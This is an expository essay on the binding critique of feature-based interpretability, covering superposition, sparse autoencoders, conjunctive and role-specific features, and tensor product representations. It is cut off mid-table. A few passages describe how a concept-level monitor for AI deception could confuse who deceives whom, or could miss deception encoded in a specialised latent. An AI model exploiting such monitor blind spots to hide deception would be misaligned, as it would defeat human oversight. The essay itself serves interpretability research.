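# Can feature-based interpretability answer the binding critique?

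## What is the binding critique, and what would answer it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, with the aim of describing that computation in terms a person can check. A network's intermediate results are lists of numbers called activation vectors. Much of the field's recent work treats such a vector as a sum of simpler parts, each standing for one recognisable property, or feature, such as the text being in French or being about a dog. Feature-based interpretability explains a network's internal state by listing the active features and the strength of each.

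The binding critique is an objection to explanations of this form. Binding means representing which features, entities or roles belong together. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" both involve a dog, a man and a biting, so a list of those three items fits both sentences. The difference can matter a lot. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that watches a language model for signs of deception. The same concepts are involved whether the model plans to trick its user or the user plans to trick the model, so a monitor that detects only the concepts will treat the two plans alike.

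### Features as directions

Researchers don't agree on how to define a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, a property that people find interpretable, and a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. The paper tentatively uses the third. The binding critique depends on which definition is chosen. Under the first, "the dog is the one that bit" is a feature just as "dog" is, so the critique fails by definition. The critique has force only if features are a limited set of reusable parts, which is also what would make a catalogue of them useful.

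A vector of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. The linear representation hypothesis, the usual assumption about how models store features, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. For example, in word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words, taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

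A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these nearly orthogonal directions to store more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles.

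Superposition makes features hard to find, since a single neuron may respond to several unrelated ones. The standard tool for the search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active items of a large dictionary. In symbols:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here h is the activation vector and ĥ is its reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_d are the dictionary's directions, and each entry of z gives the strength of one dictionary item, called a latent. Training favours a close reconstruction with few non-zero entries. For example, *AlignSAE* (2025) takes vectors of 768 numbers from the small language model GPT-2 and gives the unsupervised part of its dictionary 10,000 or 100,000 latents, depending on the task. A latent may or may not match a feature that the model uses. Interpretability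 researchers usually use "feature list" to mean the non-zero entries of z for a vector, each labelled by a person or another model.

### The residual stream and attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a residual stream, which does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so the vector at any depth is the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

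Information crosses from one position to another only through attention. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and the output of one head at position i is

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the vector at position j and A_ij is the weight that the head gives to position j. The weights come from a separate calculation: the head scores each pair of positions by x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j and turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two calculations are separable. The one that uses W_Q and W_K, the QK circuit, determines which positions a head reads from. The one that uses W_O and W_V, the OV circuit, determines what information it moves. Several replies to the binding critique depend on this separation, because features can describe what a head moves while leaving open why it moved it from there.

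### What a sum leaves out

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the feature model in its barest form:

x = Σ a_i v_i

Each v_i is a unit-length direction that represents a feature, and a_i is the feature's strength, which is zero for most features most of the time. Because the directions are nearly orthogonal, the inner product of x with v_i is approximately a_i. The list of features and the vector are therefore nearly interchangeable, which is a large part of the model's appeal.

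Now let one vector stand for each of the two sentences, with one feature for each content word:

"The dog bit the man": x = v_dog + v_bit + v_man

"The man bit the dog": x = v_man + v_bit + v_dog

Addition does not depend on order, so these are the same vector. No probe or decoder can recover who bit whom from it. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate the problem with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

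The sums would still coincide if the three directions were exactly orthogonal and the network had dimensions to spare, so superposition is not the cause. The terminology is confusing because an older literature calls the binding failure itself the "superposition catastrophe". *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the example of a scene in which red, green, apple and pear are all active, which could contain a red apple and a green pear or a green apple and a red pear. The ambiguity comes from adding the two objects' features together, whether or not dimensions are scarce. A larger dictionary of the same kind of feature would not help either.

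Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, turn the missing item into a quantity. Their feature code F records which features are present somewhere in a scene, and their object code O records which combinations are present. Anyone who knows O can work out F, but the reverse does not hold. Binding information beyond the features is then

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

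where Z is the network's representation and I(·;·) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that a scene contains either a red apple with a green pear or a green apple with a red pear, each with probability one half. F is the same both times, so a perfect feature list leaves exactly one bit unknown, and that bit is the binding.

The argument from the sum shows only that if a vector were made entirely of plain concept features, it would be the same for both sentences. Language models can often answer questions about who did what to whom, and Dawlah and colleagues found that a linear probe (a simple classifier that works on the activation vector) recovers an entity's role almost perfectly from the residual stream of three language models. So the real vectors differ, and the network contains the information about roles. The critique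 casts doubt on describing a vector as a list of concepts.

The texts "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." and "Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris." raise a further difficulty. They contain the same names and cities, and adding role labels to the list doesn't distinguish them, though it might in the dog example, where the labels would mark who bites and who gets bitten. In both texts here, Alice and Bob are residents, and Paris and London are home cities. The texts differ only in which resident goes with which city.

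### The critique and its ancestor

In their version of the binding critique, Wattenberg and Viégas argue that the success of feature-based interpretability is incomplete without an understanding of relational composition, meaning how (or whether) networks combine feature vectors to represent relationships. They accept that a growing body of evidence supports the linear picture and that methods for finding feature vectors have had impressive success. But they question whether we should expect a network to be only a "bag of features", since most computer programs use data structures far richer than sets, and programs that treat memory as a bare set of bits are notoriously hard to read.

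Wattenberg and Viégas also predict problems with searching for features. If a network has some mechanism for composition, an SAE might return several "echo" features for one concept, a possibility related to role-specific features. The search might also miss some things entirely, which they call dark matter. For example, a network could tie an entity to its attribute with an arbitrary shared marker. A search for meaningful directions could miss this marker because it would have no meaning in terms of the input or output. Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural and note that they often involve idealised settings. They also say that real networks might show no relational composition at all, which they would consider an important result.

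*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy. It focuses on propositions, which can be true or false, and finds sparse autoencoders (SAEs) better suited to concepts. An SAE may find *Australia* and *hot*, but something more is needed to show that the two combine into *Australia is hot*. Some latents may represent whole propositions, but the paper rules out a separate latent for every proposition.

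The best-known ancestor of the critique is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple units. They argued that in a classical symbol system, the expression "John loves Mary" contains "Mary" as a literal part, and the system's operations respond to such parts. The labelled nodes of a network are related only causally, by exciting or inhibiting one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered putting the roles into the features, so that the belief that John loves Mary becomes the set {+John-subject; +loves; +Mary-object}. But once the system also believes that Bill hates Sally, the combined set fits equally well with John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary. Features that name more of each fact would remove the ambiguity, but the system would need roughly as many features as a language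 has sentences. Their underlying argument, from systematicity, is that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which would be a strange coincidence if the two thoughts shared no parts.

The two critiques reach different conclusions. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about the architecture of the mind, and they granted that a network could implement a symbol system. Wattenberg and Viégas start from trained networks that already represent a lot, and ask whether a list of features explains how they do it. Showing that transformers bind entities to roles would therefore bear on the older argument but leave the newer one open, because a network may bind them in a way that its feature list omits.

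### Three things called a feature list

Much depends on what the list contains, and people use "feature list" for at least three different descriptions.

The narrowest feature-based description is the list of features active at a single position, such as the last token of a sentence. An SAE produces this list from one vector. The sum argument applies fully to this list if the features represent only individual concepts. To answer the argument, a defender has to find something else in the vector, such as features for combinations or roles, and add it to the list.

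A position-indexed list also records where each feature is active. For "the dog bit the man", it records "dog" at the second token and "man" at the fifth, so "the man bit the dog" gets a different list. This weakens the critique but does not fully answer it, because a reader still has to use their knowledge of English to infer who bit whom. The earlier noun names the biter in these sentences, but not in "the man was bitten by the dog".

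Evidence from vision shows how much can depend on this choice. Huang and colleagues measured binding information in vision transformers, which keep one vector for each patch of an image and often an extra vector that summarizes the whole. In scenes with several objects, the summary vector held less than half of the binding information, while the full set of patch vectors held nearly all of it. This result is limited to images and to what a probe can extract. The probe that succeeded on the patches used a simplified form of attention, which gave it a way to relate positions to one another that a bare table of features by position does not provide.

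The broadest description includes both features and the weights that connect them. Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later layer gives "virtual weights", which measure how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote. With these and the QK and OV circuits, a description can include how "dog" at one position affects what happens at another. *Attention as Binding* (2025) locates binding in these connections. It interprets a head's keys (W_K x_j) as roles, its values (W_V x_j) as the contents that fill them, and its attention weights as a soft form of binding.

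The sum argument no longer applies to a description of this kind, but two other questions do. The first is which causal pattern amounts to "the dog did it", and anyone who appeals to the weights needs to answer it. The weights are the same for both biting sentences, so they can separate the sentences only through what they compute on each, such as a different attention pattern. Connections between features are causal, and Fodor and Pylyshyn warned that an arrow from X to Y in a network diagram means that X affects Y, not that X is the subject of Y. The second question is whether features plus weights still count as a list, or whether the defender has conceded the critic's point.

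### Five tests for a reply

A reply to the critique can succeed in one respect and fail in another, and different replies address different respects. We can use five questions to distinguish them.

1. Do the two sentences get different descriptions? This is the least that a reply must achieve. The difference should also follow the roles and not merely the word order, so that "the man was bitten by the dog" agrees with "the dog bit the man" on who did the biting. Dawlah and colleagues build this into their materials with families of four sentences, in which the same entity appears as agent and as patient, and early and late in the sentence, across actives, passives and other constructions.

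2. Does the description show that the same dog appears in both? Two separate features, one for a biting dog and one for a bitten dog, would distinguish the sentences and hide what they have in common. That a researcher has written "dog" in both labels proves nothing. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that "Mary-subject" and "Mary-object", taken as primitive features, have no relation except in their spelling, and that labels play no part in how a network runs.

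3. Does it cover pairings never seen before? People understand at once a sentence in which a capybara bites an astronaut. A dictionary learned from data has a harder time with rare combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for an SAE to find, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare.

4. Does it keep several facts apart at once? Alice, Bob and their two cities are the simplest case. A description can pass on the dog and the man and fail here, because with a single fact there is nothing to confuse it with.

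5. Does changing the described item change the model's behaviour as predicted? If some item in the description pairs Alice with Paris, then editing that item to pair her with London should make the model answer "London" when asked where Alice lives, and should leave Bob and everything else alone.

The last question is needed because information can be present in an activation without the model using it. Wattenberg and Viégas collect reports in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour differed from the best direction for steering it, and call this a predict/control discrepancy. In their hypothetical example, each position holds information about its own token and a copy of information about the previous one. A probe for toxic content might rely on the copy and predict well, but if the next word depends mostly on the current token, deleting the copy will have little effect on the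 model's output.

Experiments by Dawlah and colleagues suggest that steering can change a model's answers about who did what without controlling how the model binds entities to roles. They studied Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT with a method called the J-lens, which assigns to each word in a model's vocabulary the direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that word. The most active of these directions give a readable list of concepts for any activation. The full residual stream contained the roles, but a linear probe recovered them less well from the part captured by the list than from a random subspace of the same size. Dawlah and colleagues then fitted a direction to the difference between an entity as agent and the same entity as patient, and pushed the activations along it. On two of the three models, the push changed the answer to questions such as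 "who treated someone?" If the direction controlled the binding, the push should also have narrowed the gap between the model's answers for a sentence in which the doctor treats someone and one in which someone treats the doctor. But the gap changed no more than it did under control pushes of the same strength, such as a push along the direction of an entity absent from the sentence.

A push can thus make a model name the doctor more often without changing who treated whom in the model's computation. In a separate experiment, the authors removed the ten most active J-lens directions. This specifically damaged binding in only one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, and they caution that size and instruction tuning are confounded in that comparison. J-lens directions come from vocabulary words, not from an SAE's dictionary, so the result is evidence against one kind of feature list but does not rule out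 others. It also sets the standard of evidence for the fifth test, which requires an edit to change the model's answers differently depending on who had which role before the edit.

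## Could a model have a separate feature for each combination?

The most direct reply to the binding critique is that a model could have a separate feature for each combination. If a model has one feature for "red square" and another for "blue circle", a list containing both already specifies which color goes with which shape. A feature for "dog bites man" would likewise specify who bites whom. Features like these are conjunctive, meaning that each stands for a combination of contents. The description is still a set of active features with their strengths, and only the dictionary of features is different.

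### Coloured shapes

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares several ways of representing coloured shapes, using examples that Thorpe devised in 1989 to illustrate how neurons might code for objects. Take three shapes (circle, triangle and square), five colours (white, red, green, blue and black), and neurons that are either on or off.

A local code has fifteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. A red circle and a blue square activate a different pair of neurons from a red square and a blue circle. As Olah points out, this code can represent any set of objects. It also gives the next layer unusual flexibility, since a single neuron there could respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles.

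The obvious way to use fewer neurons is to have five for colours and three for shapes. This works well for one object at a time, but with two objects it fails as the list for the apple and the pear did. A red circle next to a blue square activates the same four neurons as a red square next to a blue circle. Olah's note doesn't discuss this failure, but it follows directly from the coding scheme.

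Four on/off neurons can represent sixteen coloured shapes if each one gets its own pattern. Olah observes that this dense code goes back to using features for combinations, now in superposition. A linear probe cannot pick out most colours or shapes from the code, and the code cannot reliably represent two objects at once. If 0011 stood for a red circle and 0101 for a blue square, showing both would give 0111, which probably stands for something else.

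Olah uses these codes to separate superposition from composition, in which a network represents an object through independent features that combine freely. People often conflate the two under the name "distributed representation". They trade off against each other because a layer of m on/off neurons has only 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so at most m features fit. If no two features ever occur together, each needs only one pattern and about 2^m features fit, though reading them out takes a non-linear step. In between, when only a few features occur together, most combinations never arise, and the network can use the spare patterns for other features.

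This helps the conjunctive reply. A scene contains few objects and a sentence states few facts, so very few conjunctive features would be active at once, as superposition requires. But Olah values composition because it aids interpretability. A person can understand a code built from n independent parts by learning n things, but would have to learn each combination separately if every combination had its own feature.

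### The number of combinations

With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, a model would need 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million features to have one for each combination of subject, verb and object, but only 1,100 to have one for each word. If each noun also takes one of 100 adjectives, there are 100,000 noun phrases and a trillion combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to this growth.

Existing dictionaries have far fewer latents than there are simple triples. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer, and their largest dictionary had 131,072 latents. There are more than 700 simple triples for each of those latents.

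A defender can answer that researchers choose the dictionary's size and that superposition may give the model itself room for many more features. But a network also has to compute with its features, which is more demanding than storing them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) estimates that a layer with d dimensions can store and compute with about d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For GPT-2's vectors of 768 numbers, that is roughly 590,000 features. A model would need about 10,000 dimensions for the 100 million triples, which would leave no room for other features, and about a million dimensions for the trillion combinations with adjectives. These are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, but they suggest that superposition makes room for a great many combinations, though not all of them.

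So the defender is likely to add that only frequent combinations need a feature. There is some evidence that trained language models have conjunctive features for common word sequences. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports that many neurons in early layers respond to large collections of unrelated n-grams, which are sequences of adjacent tokens, and that sparse combinations of these neurons represent individual features. But these features combine words only by their order. A feature for the sequence "dog bit" would also respond to "the man who fed the dog bit the vet", in which the man does the biting.

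### Computing combinations with few neurons

Hänni and colleagues show that a layer can compute far more combinations than it has neurons. Suppose that there are m input features, each equal to 0 or 1, and that the layer has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This equals 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The design needs m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

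In the alternative design, each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs. Each possible connection is made with probability (log² m)/√d, where d is now the number of neurons. All connections have weight 1 and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron switches on when any two or more inputs in its subset are present, and no single neuron represents a particular pair.

We can read off the AND of "red" and "square" by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both features are present, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If "red" is present without "square", each of them outputs 0 unless its subset contains another active feature. This is rare when features are sparse, so the average is close to 0.

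Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed to keep every error below ε grows only as a power of log m, divided by ε². If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the network needs more neurons. The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) and its single-layer theorem gives √m, both up to logarithmic factors. Both are far below the m² neurons that the obvious design needs. A different bias extends the method from pairs to larger combinations, such as triples.

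The proof guarantees a saving only when m is large. In the sketch of the argument, d is proportional to (log⁸ m)/ε². For m = 1,000, log⁸ m is about five million, ten times the number of neurons in the obvious design. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so this figure doesn't estimate what a real network needs, but the theorem guarantees no saving for a thousand concepts. The paper considers only sparse features with two values and notes that real networks may use other kinds.

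Anyone who uses this result against the binding critique (its authors don't) faces a more basic difficulty. In a scene with a red circle and a blue square, "red" and "square" are both present, so their AND equals 1, although the scene contains no red square. Likewise, "dog AND bit AND man" equals 1 for both biting sentences. Nothing a network computes from a bare list of what is present can add information about the pairings.

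The construction therefore needs inputs that already carry some binding. If "red" and "square" refer to a patch of the image that shows a single object, their AND means "red square". If "dog" and "man" are marked with their roles, the AND of the marked features can stand for "dog bites man". Hänni and colleagues show how a network could turn such information into conjunctive features with few neurons, but the network must get that information from elsewhere.

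They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights represents all the pairwise ANDs, meaning that some set of weights could read each one off. A probe could thus find "red AND square" in a network that never learned to use it. They conclude that successful probing may be weak evidence of use, and extend this caution to sparse autoencoder latents. Conversely, a linear probe for "red" would succeed on Olah's local code by adding up the neurons for red circles, red triangles and red squares, though it seems wrong to say that the code has a feature for red. So a successful probe may not show whether a network uses parts or combinations.

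### Overlapping partial combinations

An older defence, from neuroscience, does not rely on the assumption that each combination needs its own unit. In *Minimizing Binding Errors Using Learned Conjunctive Features*, Mel and Fiser (2000) studied features that combine a few parts and respond wherever those parts appear. For example, "tar" and "rat" have the same letters, but only "tar" contains the pairs "ta" and "ar". They built a set of features step by step, each time adding those most likely to distinguish an object from the clutter around it. The resulting sets were compact and consisted mainly of small combinations. A modest number of partial combinations may therefore be enough to avoid most confusions in a given recognition task.

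O'Reilly and Busby give an even smaller example in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*. Each scene contains two objects that differ in both shape and colour, drawn from three shapes and three colours. The eighteen possible scenes form nine pairs, and the two scenes in a pair differ only in which object has which colour. Six units, one for each colour and each shape, cannot distinguish the scenes in a pair. O'Reilly and Busby add a seventh unit, which responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle, and this distinguishes the scenes in all nine pairs. For example, the unit is on for a red circle with a blue square and off for a red square with a blue circle.

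One on/off unit for a combination would not be enough for three objects. Three colours and three shapes can be paired in six ways, and the six units for individual colours and shapes are all on in every case, so the combination unit would have to distinguish six cases with only two states. O'Reilly and Busby expect a realistic system to have many combination units with overlapping responses.

They also criticise Mel and Fiser for not showing that a neural network would learn such features, or that the features would generalise. Their own network saw two objects on a four-by-four grid and answered questions such as what was at a given location or where one object was relative to the other. Its 200 hidden units had to cover 62,400 possible inputs. After training on about a quarter of these, it answered roughly 95% of questions correctly for familiar objects in new locations. For two objects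 that never appeared in training, each a new pairing of familiar features, more training did not reduce the error below about 15%. Many hidden units responded to partial combinations of object, location and relation, while others responded to location alone or to object features alone.

These results weaken the argument from numbers, because a network can keep many combinations apart without a unit for each, and it can often handle new ones. But O'Reilly and Busby did not think partial combinations solve the whole problem in the brain. They thought selective attention, which lets a system process one object at a time, also plays an important part.

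The defence is also less useful for feature lists than for brains. The label "red circle or green square or blue triangle" explains little, and the unit's activity settles the pairing only together with the activity of six others, so the binding belongs to the whole pattern. Untangling the pattern into clean features such as "red circle" would take a feature for each combination, which is as many as the model needed originally.

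A similar trade-off arises with sentences. Suppose a model has a feature for each pair of agent and verb ("dog bites") and each pair of verb and object ("bites man"). This takes 200,000 features instead of 100 million, and they still distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". But if a text says that a dog bit a man and a cat bit a girl, the active features are "dog bites", "cat bites", "bites man" and "bites girl". The same four would be active if the dog had bitten the girl and the cat had bitten the man. Features for partial combinations can therefore tell two sentences apart and still fail when a text states several facts.

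### What trained dictionaries contain

Some latents in trained sparse autoencoders do represent combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas point to two latents that Bricken and colleagues found, one for prepositions in scientific and statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. There was no latent for English prepositions in general. Each of the two latents combines a type of word with a topic, but neither indicates which noun the preposition relates to which other noun. They are therefore better evidence that combinations get latents than that latents carry binding.

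It is also unclear whether the model itself represents the combination. It may have a single direction for scientific prepositions that its later layers use, or it may have separate directions for prepositions and scientific text that the autoencoder has merged. Training favours such merging because it rewards the autoencoder for using few active latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes with six features. A small autoencoder might learn those six features and need two active latents for a blue square, while a larger one might learn all nine combinations and need only one.

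Suppose "blue" and "square" have orthogonal directions of length 1, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate latents then need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct the resulting vector. A single latent of length 1 that points halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). The usual sparsity penalty is proportional to total activation (the L1 norm), so it is almost 30% lower for the combined latent, regardless of which features the model itself uses.

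Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on data whose true features they knew. The data had two sets of two features, and each input contained one feature from each set. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, storing the members of each set in opposite directions. Sparse autoencoders trained on the compressed vectors mostly learned the four combinations. Only one of the first five autoencoders recovered any of the original features, and changing the learning rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty rarely helped. When three quarters of the inputs contained just one feature, the autoencoders were more likely to recover the original features but still often learned combinations.

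Anders and colleagues caution against generalizing too far from this result. Two sets of two features have exactly as many combinations as parts, so the autoencoder needed no extra latents to learn the combinations. And when every input is a combination, the combinations may be the more natural description of the data. With larger sets, each combination becomes rare, and they expect autoencoders to go back to learning the parts. The toy model shows that combined latents can appear without combined features in the underlying data, but not how often this happens in a language model.

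Leask and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2. They trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the 49,152 latents in an existing dictionary. The meta-SAE learned to rebuild each direction from about four items of a smaller dictionary. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into items for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the matching latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of smaller autoencoders trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

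Many latents in large dictionaries are therefore at least partly built from simpler directions. But the meta-SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The rest could contain something specific to each combination, or it could be error.

The remainder matters a great deal for binding. Suppose that the direction for each coloured shape were just the sum of the directions for its colour and its shape. Then

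(v_red + v_square) + (v_blue + v_circle) = (v_red + v_circle) + (v_blue + v_square)

An autoencoder could rebuild this vector from "red square" and "blue circle" or from "red circle" and "blue square", with the same accuracy and sparsity. The model's vector is the same for both scenes, so either pairing would come from the autoencoder rather than the model. A conjunctive latent can answer the critique only if its direction includes something that the directions of its parts do not.

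To test whether the model uses that extra component for binding, a researcher could isolate it and remove it from the model's activations. If the model does use it, the model should then fail to match colours to shapes but still answer correctly that red and square were both present. A readable label or a low reconstruction error can't replace this experiment, because neither shows how the model uses the component.

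### New pairings and shared parts

Combinations absent from the training data are hard to handle with a separate feature for each combination, because a local code has no neuron for them. Restricting features to frequent combinations makes this worse, because the critique then applies to rare combinations too. If "dog bites man" has a feature and "man bites dog" does not, someone reading the list of active features might guess "man bites dog" from the absence of "dog bites man", but nothing in the list would show it. Facts introduced in a prompt are harder still. Alice may live in Paris in one text and in London in the next, and there is no reason to expect training to have favoured either pairing.

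A network with a general rule for producing combinations would not have to learn each one separately. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss one such rule from older work on vector representations. It takes the vectors for two items, multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and projects the resulting table back to a vector of ordinary size. From m features, this yields m² potential directions, one for every ordered pair, including pairs that never occurred in training. Wattenberg and Viégas report mixed evidence that real networks use such rules. The results are largely negative for CLIP, a model that relates images to text, but there are some positive signs in recurrent networks. If a language model did use such a rule, the rule would be a much better explanation than a list of the m² directions it produces.

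Separate features for "red square" and "red circle" also hide what the two have in common, as "Mary-subject" and "Mary-object" did. A network with a local code can still respond to red things in general, since a later neuron can add up all the red features, but then the common element is in the later weights and missing from the list of features. If a dictionary has a separate latent for deception in exams, its general deception latent may not activate there, and a monitor that checks only the general latent will then miss the deception.

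Meta-SAEs offer a partial remedy, since they can show that two latents have a part in common. The description then groups the parts instead of only listing them, with red and square in one group and blue and circle in another. This shows which colour goes with which shape, the information that the critics found missing. Grouping may be enough for coloured shapes, but it is not enough for the biting sentences, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" break down into the same three parts. The description would also have to record which part plays which role.

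## Could features that name a role do the work with fewer features?

A model could also record roles by having a separate feature for each word in each role. With these role-specific features, "the dog bit the man" activates "dog as the one who acts" and "man as the one acted on", and "the man bit the dog" activates a different pair. For 1,000 nouns in two roles and 100 verbs, this takes 2 × 1,000 + 100 = 2,100 features, while a separate feature for each full combination would take 100 million.

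### A matrix for each role

The model would not have to learn all 2,100 features separately. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme that represents the ordered pair (x, y) as

r = Ax + By

Here x and y are the vectors for two contents, and A and B are fixed matrices, one for each role. Swapping the contents gives Ay + Bx, which differs from r by (A − B)(x − y). In the plain sum, A and B are both the identity matrix, so this difference is zero and the order is lost. With two different matrices, the difference is generally not zero.

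With a third matrix C for the verb, the biting sentences become

"The dog bit the man": r = A v_dog + C v_bit + B v_man

"The man bit the dog": r = A v_man + C v_bit + B v_dog

To find out whether the dog did the biting, we take the inner product of r with A v_dog. For the first sentence, this is

⟨A v_dog, A v_dog⟩ + ⟨C v_bit, A v_dog⟩ + ⟨B v_man, A v_dog⟩

Suppose the matrices are random and orthogonal, so each one turns the space differently but preserves lengths and angles. The first term is then exactly 1. The other two are close to 0 because they compare unrelated directions. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, they would typically add an error of about 0.05. For the second sentence, all three terms are close to 0, and the inner product with B v_dog is close to 1 instead.

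The extra directions cause more interference, and Wattenberg and Viégas point out that longer lists of roles may limit how many features a model can hold.

Attention layers do something similar, since each head applies its own matrix, W_O W_V, to its input. Wattenberg and Viégas call this analogy suggestive but not exact. A single head's matrix has low rank, so it discards much of the input. The matrix might also be close to the identity, in which case A v_dog would be close to v_dog and the role would be hard to detect.

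Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, looked for operations of this kind in GPT-2's weights. They multiplied the attention matrices and several others by their own transposes. The results were close to diagonal, so the matrices roughly preserve angles, which is necessary for reading the contents back. They also found that, for more than 80% of the neurons in the first layer, a simple sum of word embeddings and attention-output directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the neuron's input weights. GPT-2 therefore has the components needed for the additive scheme. But a matrix can preserve angles without marking a role, and weights alone don't show that one matrix handles agents and another handles patients.

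### Fillers and roles

The idea of binding contents to roles by matrix algebra is older than transformers. In the late 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, in which a content (the "filler") has a vector f and a role has a vector r. Their tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of products from the previous section's rule for combining vectors. A whole structure is the sum of the tables for its filler-role pairs:

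E = Σ f_i ⊗ r_i

If the agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0, 1), the table for "the dog bit the man" has the dog's vector in its first column and the man's in its second. Other role vectors mix the columns, but it is still possible to separate the fillers as long as the role vectors are linearly independent. Each role j then has an "unbinding" vector u_j whose inner product is 1 with its own role vector and 0 with all the others, so that

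E u_j = Σ f_i (r_i · u_j) = f_j

A linear map W then compresses the table to the size of an activation vector. For a fixed role, W(f ⊗ r) is a linear function of f, so it equals Af for some matrix A that depends only on the role. A compressed tensor product is therefore a case of the additive scheme, with each role's matrix built from its role vector and the shared map W.

### Deriving an autoencoder from roles

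In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) use this algebra to explain why sparse autoencoders work. Their 29,645 sentences have the form "the linguist will see the chef" and cover every combination of five verbs with 77 occupations as subject and object. They took one vector per sentence from each of six models. Three (ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B) are embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. The others (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B) are language models, for which they used the last layer's vector at the full stop.

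Zhang and McCoy first trained an encoder for each model. The encoder takes a sentence as three filler-role pairs, such as (linguist, subject). It learns a vector for each filler and role, a map W and a constant b, so that applying W to the table E and adding b approximates the model's own vector h. On sentences not used in training, the encoders explained 90 to 94% of the variance in vectors from the embedding models and 64 to 74% in vectors from the language models.

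They then derived the autoencoder's features from the encoder. To detect "linguist as subject" in h, they subtract b, undo W with an approximate inverse W⁺, unbind the subject role, and take the inner product with the linguist's filler vector:

s(h) = f_linguist · (Ê u_subject), where Ê is W⁺(h − b) arranged as a table

Each step is linear apart from the constant, so the calculation reduces to one direction and one bias, the same form a sparse autoencoder uses to compute a latent before applying ReLU. Repeating this for 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs gives 159 dictionary items without training an autoencoder.

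Zhang and McCoy compared these dictionaries with two trained kinds, an ordinary top-k autoencoder, which keeps only the k most active latents, and a supervised autoencoder, which had an extra training signal that tied its 159 latents to the same 159 concepts. "Quality" in the table is the probability that a latent is more active on a random sentence with its concept than on one without it, so guessing would score 50%. For the top-k autoencoders, they assigned each latent the concept it matched best on the training sentences.

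| Model | R², top-k | R², supervised | R², derived | Quality, top-k | Quality, supervised | Quality, derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.9803 | 0.9676 | 0.9289 | 72.52% | 99.99% | 99.77% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.9889 | 0.9866 | 0.9679 | 92.63% | 97.26% | 99.98% |
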